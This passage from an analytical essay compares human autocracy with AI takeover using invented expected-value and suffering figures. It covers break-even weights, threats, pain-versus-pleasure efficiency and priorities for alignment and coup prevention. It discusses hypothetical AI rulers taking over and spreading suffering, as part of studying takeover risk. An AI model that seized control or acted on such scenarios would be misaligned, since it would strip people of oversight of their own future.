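To see where they part, give each ruler two numbers. G is expected positive value, as a share of the best achievable. B is expected suffering, on a scale where 1 means as much suffering as the best achievable future contains good. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the ruler might turn out, with likelier ones counting for more. If w is the weight on suffering, a ruler's overall value is G − wB. When human rule has more of both, the two rulers are equally good at one particular weight, the break-even weight:

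w* = (G_human − G_AI) / (B_human − B_AI)

Below that weight human rule is better, and above it AI rule is better.

### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented. "Wanted" suffering comes from rulers who want others to suffer, and "side-effect" suffering comes from rulers pursuing something else.

| | Human rule | AI rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive value (G) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
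| Wanted suffering | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Side-effect suffering | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Total suffering (B) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The 0.0005 could represent a 0.5 per cent chance of an autocrat who turns a tenth of everything within reach into torment. Side-effect suffering is higher under human rule because a human might create servants, worshippers and game characters that an AI making measuring sticks would have no reason to create. Human rule has 0.04 more positive value and 0.001 more suffering, so the two outcomes break even when a unit of suffering counts 40 times as much as a unit of positive value.

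At a weight of 1 on suffering, human rule scores 0.048 and AI rule 0.009. At a weight of 100, they score −0.15 and −0.09. At the break-even weight both score −0.03, which is worse than extinction. AI rule becomes worse than extinction at any weight above 10, and human rule at any weight above 25. So anyone who prefers AI rule on these figures must also think extinction would be better than either. This is true whenever human rule has more good per unit of suffering than AI rule.

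The break-even weight depends on the difference between two small and uncertain numbers, so a slight change in either can change it greatly. The earlier example in which failed training often produced malevolent AIs gave a 0.75 per cent risk that an AI ruler would spread extreme suffering across the universe. If such a ruler also used a tenth of its resources for torment, wanted suffering under AI rule would be 0.00075 and the break-even weight would rise to about 114. A little more suffering under AI rule would make human rule better at every weight.

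Davidson would probably question the top row. He thinks sadism and revenge are more likely in humans, which fits the table, but he also expects AI systems to have fairly good values. If AI rule achieved 0.06 instead of 0.01, it would be better than human autocracy on both lost value and extreme suffering.

### Who shares the agreement

Agreement on preventing suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice mainly affects side-effect suffering, because a ruler who wants people to suffer gives up something he values by sparing them. If reflection leads a ruler to remove 80 per cent of side-effect suffering but none of the suffering he wants, the result depends on which rulers reflect in this way.

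| Who removes 80% of side-effect suffering | B, human rule | B, AI rule | Break-even weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Human ruler only | 0.0008 | 0.001 | None: human rule is always better |
| AI ruler only | 0.002 | 0.00028 | About 23 |
| Both | 0.0008 | 0.00028 | About 77 |

If only humans come to agree about suffering, the conflict between the two comparisons disappears. Removing anything over two-thirds of the suffering is enough, so the human ruler doesn't need to remove the full 80 per cent. But if AI systems also agree, AI rule again has less suffering, and anyone who gives suffering enough weight will prefer it. The row in which only the AI removes suffering is also plausible, because an AI with some training in kindness might notice the suffering of digital workers while an autocrat avoided thinking about it.

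When both rulers share the agreement, more agreement helps human rule only up to a point. Even if both removed all side-effect suffering, human rule would still have 0.0004 more wanted suffering than AI rule, and the break-even weight would be 100. Wanted suffering makes up a quarter of the total under human rule at the start and more than three-fifths after the 80 per cent cut in side-effect suffering. As reflection prevents more careless harm, the comparison depends increasingly on the few rulers who would harm people deliberately.

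### Adding threats

Executed threats raise B and slightly lower G. If they added 0.001 to the suffering under human rule and nothing under AI rule, the gap in suffering would double and the break-even weight would fall from 40 to 20. If they added 0.001 under each, both futures would be worse but the break-even weight would stay at 40.

If 1 per cent of all resources went to executed threats, as in the earlier example, this would overwhelm everything else in the table. If it happened only under human rule, the break-even weight would be about 3.6. Giving in to threats avoids the suffering but loses positive value. An autocrat who gave a fifth of his resources to extortionists would achieve 0.04 instead of 0.05, and the break-even weight would be 30.

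It may also be a mistake to estimate G and B separately. A commenter on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) pointed out that groups who want to fill the universe with pleasure are the ones a rival could extort by threatening to fill it with pain. If nobody powerful cares about experiences, such threats are useless, but nobody will create much pleasure either. Futures with a lot of expected pleasure may therefore also carry more risk of torment. Another commenter asked whether rivals might promise extreme pleasure as often as they threatened extreme pain, which would weaken the link. The link also matters less for a ruler with no rivals.

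### How people choose a weight

Althaus distinguishes two ratios that people easily confuse. A person's N-ratio (N for normative) is w, the weight they give to bads compared with goods. Their E-ratio (E for expected) is how much good they expect the future to contain for each unit of bad. Someone whose N-ratio is higher than their E-ratio expects the future to be worse than nothing.

In the original example, the E-ratio is 25 for human rule and 10 for AI rule. A person with an N-ratio of 15 would think human rule is better than extinction and AI rule is worse than extinction. But E-ratios alone don't show which ruler is better. Human rule has the higher E-ratio but is still worse than AI rule at weights above 40, because it contains more suffering as well as more good.

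Tobias Baumann guesses that disagreement about how much to prioritise s-risks comes more from differences in people's N-ratios than in their E-ratios. He says that someone with his factual beliefs and MacAskill's values would probably have some concern about s-risks but not make them a top priority.

N-ratios vary from person to person. In the comments on *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, one person thought they would accept a year in the worst possible hell followed by a year in the best possible heaven, though they found such extremes hard to imagine. Another would refuse even if the heaven lasted a thousand years, and probably even if it lasted forever. With the figures in the example, these two people would choose different rulers. Average survey answers don't help decide between their views, because they range from less than two to about 100 depending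 on the question.

One person can also have different N-ratios for different kinds of suffering. Althaus imagines a woman who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing. If someone gives wanted suffering a weight of 100, because it would mostly be torture, and side-effect suffering a weight of 5, human rule scores −0.0075 and AI rule −0.0045. The average weight on the suffering under human rule is about 29, well below 40, but AI rule still scores higher because less of its suffering is torture.

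Moral theories differ as much as people do about how much weight to give suffering. A classical utilitarian gives it a weight of 1 and would clearly choose human rule in the example, as would anyone whose weight is in the range of 4 to 10 that MacAskill suggests. Some suffering-focused views give suffering a much higher weight. Others hold that no amount of good can justify extreme suffering, and on those views only B matters and AI rule is better.

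The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another view, called the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it can still care about the happiness of people who already exist. But nearly all the positive value in the example would belong to people the ruler had yet to create, so almost none of it would count. Even at a weight of 1, a small difference in suffering could then decide the comparison. The fate of the eight billion people now alive would also matter far more than on the total view.

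A view that gives extreme suffering absolute priority need not favour AI rule. According to a summary of Mogensen's *The Weight of Suffering*, such a view could give priority only to lives below some threshold of misery, and the threshold could be so low that we might reasonably doubt whether any life will ever fall below it. If overworked digital minds stayed above it, only the victims of deliberate torture would get priority. If neither ruler had any chance of creating a life below it, positive value would again help decide between them. The summary adds that accepting this view doesn't commit anyone to causing human extinction, because a theory about how good populations are doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

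### Whether pain takes less energy than pleasure

The weight w is a moral judgement, but B also depends on how much suffering a ruler could produce with given resources, which is a factual question. Shulman's post addresses this question by imagining computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and equivalent hardware for pain, which he calls dolorium. He thinks a civilisation that devoted even a modest share of its resources to either would produce so much that all other pleasure and pain would be negligible by comparison.

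Shulman assumes by default that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, because pain would need whatever pleasure needs in order to matter, such as access to memory and decision-making. Someone who gives pleasure and pain equal weight should then be optimistic about the future if they expect moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks fairly weak benevolence could be enough for that.

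The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pleasure goes with order and pain with disorder, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage in animals, but the designer of an artificial mind needn't copy this link. His answer works for minds that feel pleasure regardless of what is happening around them, but less well for minds whose happiness depends on true beliefs about a good world, because someone has to build that world. People who think the best lives need real friendship, love and achievement therefore have more reason to expect good things to take more energy than agony.

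There may be no pleasure as intense as the worst pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes views on which people mainly want to satisfy needs and desires, so that a perfectly content person has no greater pleasure to reach.

Knutsson (2017) thinks the question is too unclear to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which would require a unit of fear and an equal unit of pride. One proposed unit for pleasure and pain is the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear what this would mean for hardware. A machine designed to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike us as suffering especially badly. Knutsson points out that maximizing total pain needn't mean maximizing its intensity, and that dolorium might be easier to build than hedonium even if the two were equally efficient once running.

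This objection applies to B as well, since B assumes that we can say when an amount of suffering is as large as an amount of good. We could avoid hedons by asking about specific choices. For example, Althaus proposes asking how many people would have to live in a utopia for you to create it, if creating it meant that 100 other people would suffer extremely. An answer of 4,000 would give a ratio of 40 to 1 for those two kinds of life, but we couldn't infer from it what weight to give to other lives, or to minds we can't imagine.

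If we set this problem aside, efficiency could still change the result. Suppose pain takes a quarter as much energy as pleasure. A ruler who wants suffering and looks for the most efficient way to cause it would then create four times as much. Side-effect suffering wouldn't change, because nobody designs it to be as intense as possible. Total suffering would be 0.0035 under human rule and 0.0013 under AI rule, and the break-even weight would fall to about 18.

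Shulman's view also casts doubt on how the example divides suffering between the two kinds. He thinks hardware designed for other tasks would produce several orders of magnitude less pleasure or pain. If digital workers suffered only a thousandth as much per unit of energy as dolorium, even a universe full of them would contain only 0.001 units of suffering, less than the table gives for side effects under human rule. Side effects would then matter very little. Without them, the break-even weight would be 100, and agreement on preventing suffering when that takes few resources would barely change it.

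### When value has a limit

Under G − wB, twice as much good is twice as valuable. Many people find this implausible at very large scales, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss views on which the value of good things approaches a limit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, they think it makes little practical difference, because humanity could affect only a tiny part of that total, and over such a small range value still rises almost in proportion to the amount of good. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the comparison of rulers can change completely.

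Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the limit, and about 10^22 star systems are within reach. Treating the expected figures as certain for simplicity, human rule would produce as much good as 5 × 10^20 flourishing systems and AI rule as much as 10^20. Both are so close to the limit that the difference is negligible. Human rule would also produce as much suffering as 2 × 10^19 systems in agony and AI rule half as much. What happens next depends on how the view combines the two:

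- If it values good and suffering separately and suffering has no limit, human rule is about twice as bad as AI rule, and both are far worse than extinction.
- If it values them separately and suffering has an equal limit, both rulers score about zero.
- If it subtracts the suffering from the good before applying the limit, both rulers achieve almost everything worth achieving.

So the same two futures can count as nearly perfect or horrific, depending on the view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the least implausible view is to total good and suffering separately, with no limit on how much suffering can count against a future. Subtracting suffering from good first has strange consequences. If the two balanced exactly across millions of galaxies, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. A limit on how much suffering can count is also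 hard to defend, because once a future was bad enough, any amount of further torment would hardly make it worse.

Someone who accepts their preferred limited view should therefore care mostly about which ruler causes less suffering, even if they weigh a unit of suffering no more heavily than a unit of good.

### Agreement as a reason for more weight

If people agree that suffering is bad but disagree about what is best, it might seem sensible to concentrate on suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a version of this argument based on moral uncertainty, in which you could choose what is good on the widest range of plausible theories instead of what is best on the theory you find most convincing. Sotala and Gloor similarly call preventing s-risks the common interest of many value systems. Althaus thinks that far more possible futures would seem extremely bad to 99.5 per cent of people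 than would seem extremely good to as many, and that there might be almost none of the second kind.

Disagreement about the good can by itself make preventing extreme suffering matter more than creating a good future, as the earlier table of four futures shows. The hedonist, the perfectionist and the believer in satisfied preferences each scored their favourite future at 100, and none scored mass torture below −100. If you think each of them is equally likely to be right, mass torture averages about −83, while the best of the other futures averages only 40. Preventing torture is then worth about twice as much as creating the best of these futures, although none of the three gives torture more weight than their own ideal.

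But G may already include this effect. The share of positive value that a human ruler achieves is low partly because you don't know which ideal is right, and the ruler will probably choose another one. If G already includes that uncertainty, raising w for the same reason counts it twice.

A more basic objection is that agreement shows neither that a belief is true nor that its subject is important. Humans could agree about suffering because they share a bias, and AI models could agree because they learned from the same texts. Everyone agrees that mild headaches are bad, but that doesn't make preventing them more important than justice or knowledge, whose value people dispute. Agreement that suffering is bad shows that w is above zero, but only agreement about how much priority to give it would show that w is high, and people disagree about that.

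Averaging over moral theories doesn't settle the weight either, because the theories have no common scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant society limited to our solar system, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst possible future. They consider three equally likely theories, and on one of them the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

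If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three theories, the cautious option averages about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. The one theory with a terrible worst case determines this result, even though the other two favour the ambitious option. Adjusting for how widely each theory's scores vary makes the options nearly equal, and comparing the theories in pairs favours the ambitious one.

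Wide agreement about suffering is a good reason to give it some weight, and perhaps a modest reason to give it more weight than goods that people dispute, but it can't justify a weight as high as 40. The agreement is more useful as a basis for cooperation, because people who give suffering very different weights can work together on anything that reduces suffering without getting in the way of their other aims.

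### What to prevent first

Choosing priorities also requires comparing each takeover with a future without one, since people who prevent a takeover usually hope that nobody will take over. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this third future would achieve 0.1 of the best achievable value and contain 0.001 units of suffering. For the original example, the table shows how much each takeover would lose compared with that future. The last column shows how much better human autocracy would be with half as much suffering.

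| Weight on suffering | Loss from human autocracy | Loss from AI takeover | Gain from halving suffering under autocracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

At every weight in the table, both takeovers are worth preventing and neither is twice as bad as the other. How likely each is and how much people can do about it could easily matter more than which is worse. If AI takeover were three times as likely as human autocracy and equally hard to prevent, preventing it would have priority even at a weight of 100.

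The ranking matters most when a precaution reduces one risk but increases the other, such as training AI systems to obey their owners. Removing one percentage point of AI takeover risk justifies accepting up to 1.8 points of extra coup risk at a weight of 1, but only 0.6 points at a weight of 100. If agreement about suffering covers human rulers but not AI systems, AI takeover is worse at every weight, and everyone should be willing to accept some extra coup risk to prevent it. If the agreement covers both, only people with weights above about 77 should be more worried about a coup than about AI takeover. If Davidson is right and AI rule is better overall, preventing coups should come first.

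The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, because it could help malevolent people control AI and make near misses more likely. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* concludes that such research is probably good even for people who care mainly about suffering, especially with certain precautions. In the example, at a weight of 100, replacing AI takeover with a future in which nobody takes over gains 0.09, while replacing it with human autocracy loses 0.06. Successful alignment would therefore be good on balance unless more than 60 per cent of the AI takeovers it prevented became human autocracies instead. Precautions against coups would make that less likely.

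But a future without a takeover might contain more suffering than assumed. If rival powers carried out threats against one another and B rose to 0.003, that future would score −0.2 at a weight of 100, worse than either takeover. People who give suffering a very high weight therefore have reason to work on preventing threats as well as takeovers.

Some work could reduce suffering whoever ends up in power. At a weight of 1, halving the suffering under a human autocracy is worth only a fiftieth as much as preventing the autocracy, so halving the suffering would have to be far easier to deserve the same effort. At a weight of 40, it is worth almost half as much. MacAskill suspects that trying to make good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones,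 and notes that many people who work on s-risks have found it very hard to tell which actions help. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that s-risks are very neglected and that preventing the worst outcomes may not require solving all of alignment.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people who disagree about whether humanity's survival is good can still support reducing s-risks. It compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets lead to astronomical suffering. Whether people want more tickets or fewer, they can agree to make the existing ones safer. The paper also suggests reducing many risk factors moderately instead of trying to eliminate one, since the worst outcomes probably need several at once. In the earlier example of a cruel autocrat, the 0.5 per cent risk of suffering across the universe was the product of three probabilities. Halving all three would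 cut that risk to an eighth, or about 0.06 per cent.

Some of the measures apply to only one kind of ruler. Safeguards that keep sadistic or vengeful people away from powerful AI would reduce wanted suffering under human rule. Davidson suggests changing how AI systems are trained. A system learning to write software could work in a simulated company, where its trainers would sometimes reward it for treating colleagues and customers well in addition to finishing its tasks. He thinks this would make the system less likely to take over and more likely to create a good future if it did.
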